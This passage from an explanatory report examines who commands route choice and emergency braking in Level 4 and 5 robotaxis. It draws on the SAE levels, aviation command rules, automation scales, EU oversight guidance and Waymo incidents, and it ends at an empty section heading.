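# Human command over route choice and collision avoidance in Level 4 and Level 5 driving

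## Who decides what in a Level 4 or Level 5 car

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to drive a car on public roads. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 4 and 5, the system steers, brakes, monitors the road and responds to its own failures, and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. The public mostly encounters these systems in robotaxis, which passengers summon by phone and which arrive with nobody in the driver's seat.

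Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. That same month, Waymo began opening its cars to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo next expanded its territory in late October, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

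### One trip, five decisions

Suppose a passenger in San Diego uses an app to request a ride to the railway station. The company's software confirms that the station is inside the service area and picks a route on city streets, although the freeway would be quicker. Two blocks later, the car moves into the left lane to pass a delivery van. It slows beside a row of parked cars in case a door opens. Then a cyclist comes out between two of them, and the car brakes hard and stops before reaching her.

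Someone or something decided five things on that ride: the destination, the route, the lane, the speed past the parked cars and the emergency braking. (Calling these "decisions" implies only that each could have gone another way, not that software decides as a person does.) The time available for them varied widely. The passenger could have thought about her destination for a week, while the braking had to begin within a fraction of a second.

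In 1985 the psychologist John Michon proposed dividing the driver's work into strategic, tactical and operational effort, a division SAE International adopts. Strategic effort is trip planning, which covers whether, when and where to go, how to travel and which route to take. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or judging when to overtake. Operational effort consists of the split-second corrections to steering, braking and accelerating that keep a car in its lane or clear of a sudden obstacle.

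SAE International bases its levels only on the tactical and operational work, which it calls the dynamic driving task. This task covers everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes trip scheduling and the "selection of destinations and waypoints". An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. Under these definitions, the trip to the station divides as follows.

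| Decision | Michon's level | Part of the dynamic driving task? | What settles it on the ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the station | Strategic | No | The passenger's request |
| Take city streets, not the freeway | Strategic | No | Routing software, within limits that the company sets |
| Change lanes for the van | Tactical | Yes | The ADS |
| Slow beside the parked cars | Tactical | Yes | The ADS |
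| Brake for the cyclist | Operational | Yes | The ADS |

The last row fits a machine less well than the others. Michon was writing about human drivers, and SAE International describes operational effort as reactions that "can be considered pre-cognitive or innate", such as braking before thinking. Software may work differently. May Mobility (2026), an American developer of driverless vehicles, claims in a press release that its system runs hundreds of simulated futures every 200 milliseconds, each reaching up to 10 seconds ahead, and rejects any action that fails its safety parameters. If this description is accurate, the same kind of calculation can produce an emergency stop or a lane change, and engineers presumably set the parameters long before the car meets a hazard. People could therefore help decide in advance how a machine brakes in an emergency, which they cannot do with a human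 reflex.

### What separates Levels 3, 4 and 5

Every ADS, from Level 3 upward, performs the entire dynamic driving task while it is switched on. The levels differ in what happens when the ADS cannot carry on, and in where it can work at all. SAE International uses three terms to draw these lines:

- The fallback is the response to a failure that prevents the ADS from driving reliably, or to the car's leaving the conditions that its designers planned for. A person can respond by taking over the driving or by bringing the car to a safe stop. An ADS responds by bringing it to a safe stop.
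- The minimal risk condition is that stop: a stable, stationary state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the ADS may reach it by halting in its lane, by pulling on to the shoulder or by returning the car to its depot.
- The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system, including places, types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

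Levels 3 and 4 differ in who handles the fallback. A Level 3 ADS may hand the problem to a person, the "fallback-ready user", and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. The user need not watch the road but must stay awake. A Level 4 ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, so anyone in the car is a passenger and can sleep throughout. An ADS that can stop itself safely in most situations in its domain but needs a person for the rest is still Level 3.

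The only difference between Level 4 and Level 5 is that a Level 5 ADS has no limited operational design domain. It must handle any combination of road and conditions in its region of the world that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flood.

No Level 5 car appears to be in service in late 2026. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* notes that Waymo's own safety research classes its system as Level 4 because the cars run only within defined limits. Gabriel Seiberth, a manager at the engineering firm EDAG, thinks that nobody can build a Level 5 car. Auto.cz's *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr*, a Czech account of an interview with him, gives two of his reasons: the car would have to work everywhere without preparation such as mapping, and trained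 models fail in situations that they did not meet in training. The first requirement is stricter than SAE International's standard, which gives a car that can drive on all *mapped* roads in the United States as an example of Level 5. The second reason assumes that machine learning will not overcome this weakness, while developers expect that it will. May Mobility advertises a system that copes with situations outside its training data, but the claim comes from a press release, which is weak evidence.

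The step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes who is in command less than it might seem. Engadget notes that a Level 5 car would be no more independent in a particular manoeuvre than a Level 4 car. The step would remove one human decision, the designers' choice of where and when the system can run. People could still impose a similar limit, because a car that the law or a business plan confines to one country can still count as Level 5.

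The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify the level, and treats it as a statement of what the designers intended.

### What the level number leaves open

"Level 4" does not specify who picks the route, because strategic choices lie outside the dynamic driving task. SAE International excludes these choices because it regards them as the user's, even where navigation software does part of the work. In the standard, "user" includes people who never sit in the car. SAE International says that in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may handle the timing, the routes and even the selection of destinations, in accordance with purposes that the user defines. It identifies this user as the dispatcher or the organisation that dispatches the cars, and does not mention the passenger.

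The standard's examples differ in who or what chooses the route. One Level 4 vehicle carries people around a corporate campus along a route the dispatcher specifies. Another Level 4 vehicle delivers supplies in a business district, where the dispatcher specifies the roads but not necessarily the routes over them. An automated truck has a design domain that consists of a seaport and the roads to one distribution centre, so whoever fixed the domain also fixed the route. The user of the Level 5 car on mapped American roads enters a destination, and the car navigates there.

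The roads open to these cars can also change while the cars are in service. Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways because they had entered construction zones, according to a June news round-up by Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Such a change alters the route of every passenger whose trip would have used a freeway, whatever the passenger prefers. The reason for a limit need not be technical. SAE International observes that a design domain may reflect expected revenue or a manufacturer's approach to risk.

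The level number does, however, determine what performs collision avoidance. Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car falls outside the levels because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. But when an ADS is driving, as at Level 4 or 5, avoiding crashes is part of the driving task, and the ADS does the braking. SAE International even counts responses to urgent, safety-critical events as normal operation, so the hard braking for the cyclist is neither a fallback nor a sign of failure. The level number doesn't settle whether any person ordered the braking or could have forbidden it.

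### The people who might be in command

Several people could claim some say in the trip to the station. The standard defines most of their roles. Its terms for remote support are fairly new, and SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists them among the main changes in that year's revision.

- The passenger has, in the standard's words, "no role in the operation of that vehicle". She does choose where to go. She may also be able to demand a stop, for instance by pulling an emergency lever, and the ADS then brings the car to a halt.
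- The dispatcher puts the car into service by switching on the ADS, usually after someone has checked that the car is fit to run. In a fleet, software can do this for many cars at once.
- A remote assistant is a person elsewhere who sends the ADS information or advice when it meets something it cannot manage, such as a path around unannounced roadworks. The ADS goes on driving throughout.
- A remote driver is also elsewhere, but steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS on both steering and speed.
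- The operating company runs the fleet, authorises trips and deals with the police and emergency services. It may employ the dispatchers and remote assistants, or hire other firms to supply them.
- Engineers at the manufacturer set the system's requirements and its operational design domain, and they do so before the passenger has opened the app.
- Regulators and lawmakers can decide whether the car may be on the road and on what terms. The standard has no role for them. It describes technical functions and imposes no requirements on anyone.

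These roles can change hands during a trip. A dispatcher with the right equipment can become a remote driver, and the same employee may dispatch cars one minute and assist them the next. Hubbard found that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, so any human command on those miles has to come from someone outside the car.

SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" to describe these people's roles. The word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings, and saying that a driver lacks control may wrongly suggest "the loss of all human authority". The standard also rejects "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and otherwise "obey the commands of users".

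The dispatcher who switches on the ADS can fairly be said to command the car. A passenger who asks to take over the driving in a car with a steering wheel has less command, since the standard allows the ADS to delay the handover until it is safe. When a cyclist appears, the ADS brakes without waiting for an order from any user. If anyone commands the car at that moment, they must do so in some other way, perhaps through the engineers' earlier choices or the company's rules.

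A person commands a car if they have recognised authority to order or forbid what it does and the power to enforce those orders. They might command the route but not the brakes, or share command with someone who has never seen the street. We therefore need to ask separately, for each decision, which people, if any, command it.

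## What it means to be in command

Being in charge of a driverless car can mean any of four things. Control is direct or indirect influence over what the car does. Supervision is watching the driving and being ready to step in. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome. Command, as before, is the authority to give orders and the power to enforce them. In an ordinary car with one person in it, the driver has all four, so it hardly matters which one we mean. The distinction matters once other people or machines are involved, because one person may no longer have all four.

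A passenger in an ordinary taxi commands the destination without controlling, supervising or being responsible for the driving. She tells the driver to go to the station, and he goes there. She isn't steering, she may be reading her phone rather than watching the road, and nobody would expect her to pay if he hit a bollard.

A ship's master also remains in command while he is asleep in his cabin, although he is neither steering nor watching. An officer on the bridge keeps the watch, following the instructions the master left for the night, and a sailor turns the wheel. The master's case is less pure than the taxi passenger's because, unlike the passenger, he has to answer for what happens. The sailor has control without command, since he moves the rudder only on someone else's order.

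A driving instructor supervises the learner. If the car has a second brake pedal, the instructor also has a form of control, because he or she can stop the car. In the learner's own car, without a second pedal, the instructor may see a collision coming and only be able to shout. Responsibility can exist without either supervision or control. If a child breaks a neighbour's window while his mother is at work, and the local law makes her pay, she is responsible for something she did not order, did not see and could not have stopped.

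It follows that a robotaxi passenger might command something even though she isn't driving, and that a court could hold a company liable for a crash even if no one at the company commanded what the car did.

### The pilot in command

Aviation has a well-developed idea of command over an automated vehicle, which in the United States starts from a legal rule. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain this in writing if the regulator asks. *Who's the Boss*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), likens this authority to that of captains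 in the days of sail.

A further airline rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), puts the captain in command of the crew as well as the aircraft. The captain has full authority over the other crew members' duties, even without the certificates needed to perform them. By the same reasoning, a person's inability to brake as fast as a driverless car does not by itself rule out their being in command of it.

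Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, asked what automation has to be like if pilots are to keep this kind of command. Charles Billings was a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. He took it as an axiom that the human operator bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and built his principles on that:

1. The human operator must be in command.
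2. To command effectively, the operator must be involved, which means having an active role.
3. To be involved, the operator must be informed, through a continuing flow of information about the state and progress of the flight.
4. The operator must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail. The automation must therefore behave predictably, or the operator could not tell a fault from normal behaviour.
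5. The automation must also monitor the operator, because people fail too.
6. Each must know what the other intends, since neither can otherwise recognise the other's mistakes.

The second principle is the most contestable. The sleeping master seems to be a counterexample, since he is in command without being involved. But Billings was describing effective command, and he counted an operator as active whether he flew the aircraft by hand or managed the people and machines to whom he had delegated the flying. A master who has left orders for the night, and whose officers will wake him if something goes wrong, is arguably still managing. It is harder to say the same of a passenger asleep in a robotaxi, who has given no instructions about the driving and whom nobody will wake for a decision.

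Billings used accidents to show how command fails when pilots lack information. When an Indian Airlines A320 crashed at Bangalore, its automation was working as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. In the China Airlines 747 accident off San Francisco, the automation was operating at its limits, and either it gave no warning or the crew did not notice. The pilots in both accidents still had authority over the aircraft, but they seem to have lacked an accurate picture of what the automation was doing. Billings conceded that there was no evidence that airliners had become less safe since the introduction of high automation, and some evidence that they had become safer.

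Experts disagreed over whether automation had changed the pilot's job at all. Billings quotes a US presidential task force that in 1981 compared a new airliner with its less automated predecessor and concluded that "the role of the pilot is unchanged". The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that researchers at two NASA centres thought later aircraft, with cockpits built around flight-management computers, had unintentionally made the pilot more of a monitor and less of a commander. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the American aviation regulator, calls for users to have an active role whatever the level of automation, because people do not stay aware of a system by passively watching it.

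Billings makes two main arguments for keeping a human in command. The first is that people can cope with situations that no designer foresaw, whereas computers could do so only in narrow and well-understood domains. This was a claim about the computers of 1991, and better machines can weaken it. The second is about fairness, and better machines don't affect it. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Sidney Dekker recalls Billings's objection to a plan for automating air traffic control, which was that people would still hold the human controller responsible, though nobody can be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. But this is a claim about how we ought to assign responsibility, and the law need not follow it, as the mother who pays for the window shows. We therefore can't infer that someone was in command because they were blamed.

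Billings excluded fully autonomous systems from his scheme. He wrote that they are not human-centred "by definition", because people have no critical role in them after designing them. A Level 4 car does not quite match this description, since dispatchers send it out and remote assistants may advise it. But Billings had in mind an operator who follows the whole journey and can take charge of it, and a robotaxi may complete a trip without such an operator.

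### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Flying an airliner on autopilot is an example of what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control. A person tells a computer what to achieve, and the computer handles the moment-to-moment control through its own sensors and actuators. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, occasionally intervening, and learning from the results.

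The two pilots of an airliner do most of a supervisor's job during a single flight. A robotaxi company divides that job among people who may never meet. Engineers instruct the system long before the trip, staff elsewhere may monitor the fleet, and the passenger supplies a destination, so there may be no single supervisor.

In 1978 Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank, who were studying undersea vehicles operated from a distance, proposed a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. (It is separate from SAE International's six levels.) Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the idea into a method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Applied to choosing a route, the ten levels look like this:

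| Level | What the computer does about the route |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the possible routes |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Takes the suggested route if the person approves |
| 6 | Takes it unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Takes it, then informs the person |
| 8 | Takes it, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Takes it, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that |
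| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

For command, the important step is from level 5 to level 6, because a person who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Their command at level 6 therefore depends on how long they have to object. Ten minutes is ample for rejecting a route, but a passenger given a quarter of a second to veto an emergency stop would have no time to use the veto and would in practice be at level 7.

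Parasuraman and his co-authors also recognised that a machine can do a great deal of one part of a task and little of another. They separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The first two stages are highly automated in the ground-proximity warning systems that Billings described, which detect that an aircraft is flying towards terrain and sound an alarm. They leave the climb to the pilot, who still commands the last two stages. An ADS that brakes for a cyclist performs all four stages.

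The scale has well-known weaknesses. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Critics object that a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control, although a good tool can increase both. The scale is also hard to apply to a robotaxi because it describes one computer and one person, without specifying who that person is. The choice of a route might be at level 5 for a dispatcher, who approves it, and at level 7 for the passenger, who learns of it only after the car has acted on it.

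### "Human-in-command" in European guidance

European AI policy uses the word "command" in a different way. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body that advised the European Commission, issued non-binding guidelines after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight, and names three approaches to oversight. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page that repeats the group's wording, defines them as follows:

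- Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The definition adds that this is often "neither possible nor desirable".
- Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while designing the system, and can monitor it in operation.
- Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it.

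The terms are still in use. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), for example, discuss all three as key models of human oversight. But the terms can mislead readers familiar with aviation. A pilot in command follows one flight closely, whereas a human in command in the European sense may never observe any of the system's decisions.

Deciding when to use a system includes deciding not to use it. Someone who hails a robotaxi instead of taking the bus has decided when and how to use an automated system, so she appears to meet the second half of the definition. By the same reasoning, she would command a bus by boarding it and an airliner by booking a seat. This notion of command does not distinguish a passenger from a captain, so it is too weak to settle who commands a car's route or its brakes.

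The full definition is harder to satisfy because it combines the choice to use the system with the ability to oversee its overall activity. No passenger can oversee a fleet of robotaxis, but the company that operates the fleet can, and a regulator can to some extent. *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from the AI Forum in New Zealand, supports this interpretation. It describes human-in-command as people guiding the long-term use of a system and judging it by its broad aims and its effects on society. On that reading, hailing a ride does not put a passenger in command, and the human in command is more likely to be an executive.

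There is still a case for the broad reading, on which choosing to use the system is enough to be in command. A moving car makes so many small corrections that nobody could approve each one, so requiring approval would protect no one. The choice to use the system can also matter more than anything that happens afterwards. When Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways, that decision alone ruled out every freeway collision they might have had.

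*Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, reports that specialists often see the requirement as a way to preserve people's self-determination. If that is its purpose, being free to refuse a driverless ride may matter more to a passenger than having a brake pedal. Closer oversight can also be less effective than it appears. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) found that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decision-making are overly optimistic, and warned that relying on them uncritically can lead to flawed safeguards. A company that has someone monitor its cars on a screen may appear to keep a human in command even if that person can do little to direct the driving.

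These are good reasons to say that a person can command the decision to use a system, but they don't show that she also commands what the system does next. A passenger who accepts a robotaxi ride accepts the car's whole manner of driving, and can't use her acceptance to ask for a wider gap beside cyclists. Her freedom to refuse the ride doesn't help the cyclist, who never agreed to anything. She commands whether she makes the trip by robotaxi, but command over the route and the braking is a separate question.

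### Five tests of command

None of these sources provides a checklist for determining whether a given person commands a given decision. The five questions below are this report's own summary, not an established standard, though each is based on the texts above.

1. Authority: is the person entitled to give the order? The American rules on the pilot in command begin with this.
2. Information: do they know enough to give it well? This comes from Billings's third and fourth principles.
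3. Time: can the order arrive before the outcome is fixed? The limited veto at level 6 of the automation scale raises this question.
4. Effect: does the order change what happens? Supervisory control requires that the supervisor can instruct the computer and intervene.
5. Final say: can the machine overrule the person? The phrase "final authority" in the pilot's rule suggests that it should not, while at level 10 the machine ignores the person altogether.

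The decisions to which the tests apply come from the European guidelines. These decisions include whether to use the system at all, which an aviation engineer might overlook because the pilot is already on board.

The table applies the tests to two decisions each for a passenger in a conventional taxi and an airline captain flying on autopilot. For the taxi, the last question becomes whether the driver can overrule the passenger. The captain's second decision is how to adjust the wing to smooth out a gust. The A320 has an automatic function for this.

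| Test | Taxi passenger: destination | Taxi passenger: emergency braking | Captain: route | Captain: smoothing a gust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Weak; she can shout "stop", but the driving is the driver's job | Yes, normally within air traffic control's clearance | Yes |
| Information | She knows where she needs to be | Poor, if she isn't watching the road | Charts, weather and fuel readings | Feels the bump, but does not follow each adjustment |
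| Time | Usually minutes | Often less than a second | Usually minutes or more | Too little for any one adjustment |
| Effect | The driver goes there | Perhaps none; he may already be braking | The autopilot flies the new route | None on an adjustment already made |
| Final say | The driver may refuse an unsafe or unlawful request | The driver | The captain, as far as the autopilot is concerned | The automation, for each adjustment |

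A passenger in a Level 4 or Level 5 car has almost complete command over the destination but hardly any over emergency braking. An aircraft captain has far more legal authority than the passenger, yet does not command individual wing adjustments either. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether someone is "in command of the vehicle" without specifying which decision.

Most of the tests can also be met to different degrees. A captain may understand most of what the autopilot is doing, and a passenger may have five seconds to ask for a different turn rather than five minutes. If the driver has already entered the wrong lane, the passenger's request may come too late for this turn but still change the next one.

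Some of these tests matter more than others. Authority and effect follow from the definition of command, so a person who entirely lacks either one does not command the decision. A passer-by who runs into the road and makes a taxi brake affects the taxi but has no authority over it. A captain whose controls have failed still has authority, but his orders have no effect. Time matters because an order that comes too late has no effect, and it deserves its own question because an emergency may leave so little of it. A person needs information to command effectively, which was Billings's concern, but can command without it. A captain who misreads the instruments and orders a descent still commands the descent, however badly.

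Final say is the hardest to judge, because a machine may carry out nearly every order but block a few. Billings noted that some airliners had "envelope protection", which stops pilots from flying outside limits that the designers have set. While that protection is working, if the captain of an A320 pulls back too hard on the controls, the computer limits how far the aircraft responds. The captain remains the final authority in law, and can reasonably be said to command the aircraft, since the limit leaves the destination, the route and nearly every manoeuvre to the captain. But on that one point the designers' decision prevails, which matters particularly if the captain has a good reason to exceed the limit. In that situation the engineers have some command over the flight, through a decision they made years before take-off.

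## Choosing the route

Long before a passenger asks for a ride, people decide which roads the car may use and what makes one route better than another, much as engineers limit an airliner's controls years before take-off. The passenger then chooses a destination, and software works out the route.

### How software finds a route

Route planners differ in detail, but most work much like an ordinary satnav:

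1. The planner stores the roads as a graph. Each junction is a point, and each stretch of road between two junctions is a link. A one-way street is a link that runs in one direction only.
2. Each link has a cost. This is often the expected travel time, but engineers can add a charge for tolls, awkward turns or anything else they want the car to avoid.
3. The planner leaves out links the car may not use, such as roads outside its operational design domain.
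4. It searches the remaining links for the path with the lowest total cost.
5. During the trip it repeats the search from the car's current position if the costs change, for instance because of a traffic jam or a closed road.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the classic route-search method in 1959. On an invented map, a passenger's home is 2 minutes from a bridge and 4 minutes from a market. The bridge is 1 minute from the market and 8 from the station, and the market is 5 from the station. At each step, the method checks the roads from the junction nearest to home that it has not yet processed. It starts with the bridge, which cuts the time to the market from 4 minutes to 3 and gives a time of 10 to the station. The market is the next nearest junction, and going through it cuts the time to the station to 8. The quickest route is therefore home, bridge, market, station.

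Now suppose the link from the bridge to the market lies outside the design domain. The best remaining route goes straight to the market and takes 9 minutes. The trip takes a minute longer, and the passenger's screen doesn't have to show the reason.

Once people have set the map, the weight of each road segment and the exclusions, the search finds the route with the lowest total weight by arithmetic, without any judgement. People can therefore control the route only by changing one of those three inputs or the destination.

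Current services differ most visibly in which roads they exclude. A shuttle on a fixed route, like the campus vehicle in SAE International's standard, has no route to choose. A robotaxi can plan routes across its whole service area, but the excluded roads vary even within one company. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that until November 2026 Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept to city streets in places such as Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver.

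Operators reveal much less about how their planners weigh one route against another. Waymo's filings with regulators describe where its cars may drive, but the company does not appear to publish the factors its planner uses to compare permitted routes. Someone who sees a robotaxi take the slower road can't tell whether it did so because of traffic, safety or the company's electricity costs.

### Putting a price on an injury

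The costs matter most when the faster route is also the more dangerous one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Expected injuries per 10 million trips | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the planner uses the formula *cost = time + w × expected injuries*, where *w* is the number of minutes of travel that counts as equal to one injury. Then:

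- Route A costs 18 + *w* × 1/10,000,000.
- Route B costs 15 + *w* × 4/10,000,000.

The planner chooses Route A only if the extra injuries on B, weighted by *w*, outweigh the 3 minutes that B saves, so 3*w*/10,000,000 must be greater than 3. This requires *w* to exceed 10 million minutes per injury, or about 19 years. Whoever sets *w* decides between the two routes, and the passenger never sees *w*.

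The difference in risk is only 3 in 10 million for one passenger, but it adds up for a company that makes this trip 10,000 times a day. Over a year, sending every car by route B would save its passengers about 182,500 hours and cause roughly one extra injury. Somebody at the company has to decide whether to accept that trade, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

Real planners may not contain an explicit *w*. Engineers might instead add a penalty for unprotected left turns or exclude a road with a bad record, but those choices still imply a value for *w*. A planner that picks A behaves as if *w* were above 10 million minutes. One that considers only travel time in effect sets *w* to zero, although the engineers who left safety out may not have thought of that as a decision about safety.

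### What a passenger can order

A robotaxi passenger's powers mostly concern where the ride ends. In a Waymo, she can:

- name a destination;
- add stops along the way;
- ask the car to pull over, which it does once it reaches somewhere suitable;
- end the ride early and get out.

The passenger can't choose the streets, lane or speed, and she may not take the wheel. If she wants something different, she can contact the company's support staff through the screen or the app.

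A passenger can also decide whether to stay in a car that has stalled. After a power cut in San Francisco left some of its cars standing at junctions, Waymo (2026) explained its policy to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state. The company tells riders in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, but accepts that they can "exercise their judgment to leave the vehicle".

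These powers let her reject the ride as a whole but give her very little control over what happens during it. Several incidents show where that control is inadequate.

In December 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to an airport in Arizona when his Waymo began circling a car park. He filmed himself on the phone to the company's support staff as the car kept circling. His instruction was clear, and the car had neither rejected it nor received a different one, but his authority over the destination had no effect while the loop lasted.

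In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the passenger for her phone number. The car stayed still because they were blocking its way. A taxi driver might have reversed, or sounded the horn and edged forward, but she could not order the car to do either. Her right to get out did not help because leaving the car would have exposed her to the men.

Being able to leave the car may be just as useless at speed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through freeway roadworks in May 2026 with police in pursuit. Slade saw the signs and the lights and thought they were going to die. He had better information than the ADS, or at least drew the right conclusion from it. But asking the car to pull over would have helped him little if it had then parked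 among the construction vehicles. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Some passengers give no orders because they are asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who remembers soft music on his way home from a birthday party, and then Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask whether he was all right. A Level 4 passenger is entitled to sleep, and the order to take him home remains in force while he does. But he can't change that order or use his veto, and unlike the ship's master, he has not told anyone when to wake him.

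These incidents are not a measure of how often passengers get into difficulty, because people mainly report the alarming rides, and Waymo completes more than a million rides a month in California alone. They do show that passengers have the least control when they most need the car to do something other than stop.

### The company's map

The design domain gives the operating company far more control over the route than the passenger has. If the company leaves a bridge off the map, passengers cannot order the car to cross it.

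In California, the manufacturer draws that map and the state approves it. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a manufacturer to name its design domain when it applies for a permit. The manufacturer must also certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside that domain. Before first applying, a manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars must complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. It generally needs another 25,000 to enlarge the domain later.

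Approval to carry passengers in new areas can take months. The DMV approved an expansion of Waymo's domain on 21 November 2025, according to a note beside Waymo's map of northern California. Waymo also had to update its passenger safety plan, which the California Public Utilities Commission accepted almost nine months later in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo, the DMV and the commission therefore all helped determine where the cars could go before passengers in the new areas could choose a destination.

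The public has less chance to follow the changes. When the commission asked whether it should require companies to publish later modifications to their domains, Waymo said this was unnecessary because the DMV's website already describes them. That answer is partly fair, but a description of where cars may drive doesn't explain why the company drew the boundary there.

A domain can also shrink quickly, and its limits can depend on weather as well as location. In a recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent repair. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. After that date, the tighter limits might have prevented a passenger from travelling in heavy rain.

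By definition, this form of command disappears at Level 5. California's rules expressly cover Level 5 systems, but a manufacturer of one would have no excluded areas to list. The law or the company could still impose limits, but the car would be able to drive beyond them. A Level 4 boundary is hard to dispute because it usually marks the limit of what the designers trust the car to do. A company that refused to serve a district with Level 5 cars would have to give a reason other than the cars' ability.

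### Orders from public authorities

Public officials can override the company's map. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials may declare an emergency geofence, a temporary boundary that exists only in software, around an area such as a fire. Driverless cars must not enter the area, and any already inside must leave. A company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

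The official sends the order to the manufacturer, which relays it to the cars. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the manufacturer two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area". That deadline applies only to the instruction, and the cars then need time to drive out. This is fast enough to keep most cars away from a burning building, but far too slow to stop one from running over a fire hose.

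The official, not the company, sets how long the zone lasts. Some commenters objected that a draft of the rules went further than the statute. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said it had amended the definition of "avoidance area" to match the statute's wording, which refers to the period the official specifies.

A geofence bars cars from an area, and the planner finds another way. For heavy driverless lorries, the DMV also provides for orders that set the route. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes an "alternate route" that the highway patrol, the state transport department or a local authority can impose during an emergency.

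Driverless cars do not always follow officers' directions. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of Waymo's recall filings, describes a May 2026 incident in which a Waymo correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The officer had the authority to stop the car, but it obeyed only while it could detect the officer.

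#### The roadworks recall

When Waymo had trouble with closed freeways, several people and bodies tried to command the same choice of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the official record of the first recall, contains Waymo's own account. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

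A few people inside Waymo closed freeways to its passengers and then reopened them. After each set of incidents, a company committee restricted freeway driving. On 8 June the Safety Board, an apparently more senior body, decided to recall 3,871 cars. Waymo owned all of them, so it had no other owners to notify. It began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

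Waymo gave two possible causes: the ADS had failed to recognise the roadworks, or it had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If the second explanation is right, the ADS in effect treated a closed lane as less serious than some other danger, and the update changed that ranking. This concerns manoeuvres more than routes, but it resembles *w* in the invented example because engineers decide how much one hazard counts against another, and the result becomes visible only when a car drives through the cones.

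#### The November bar

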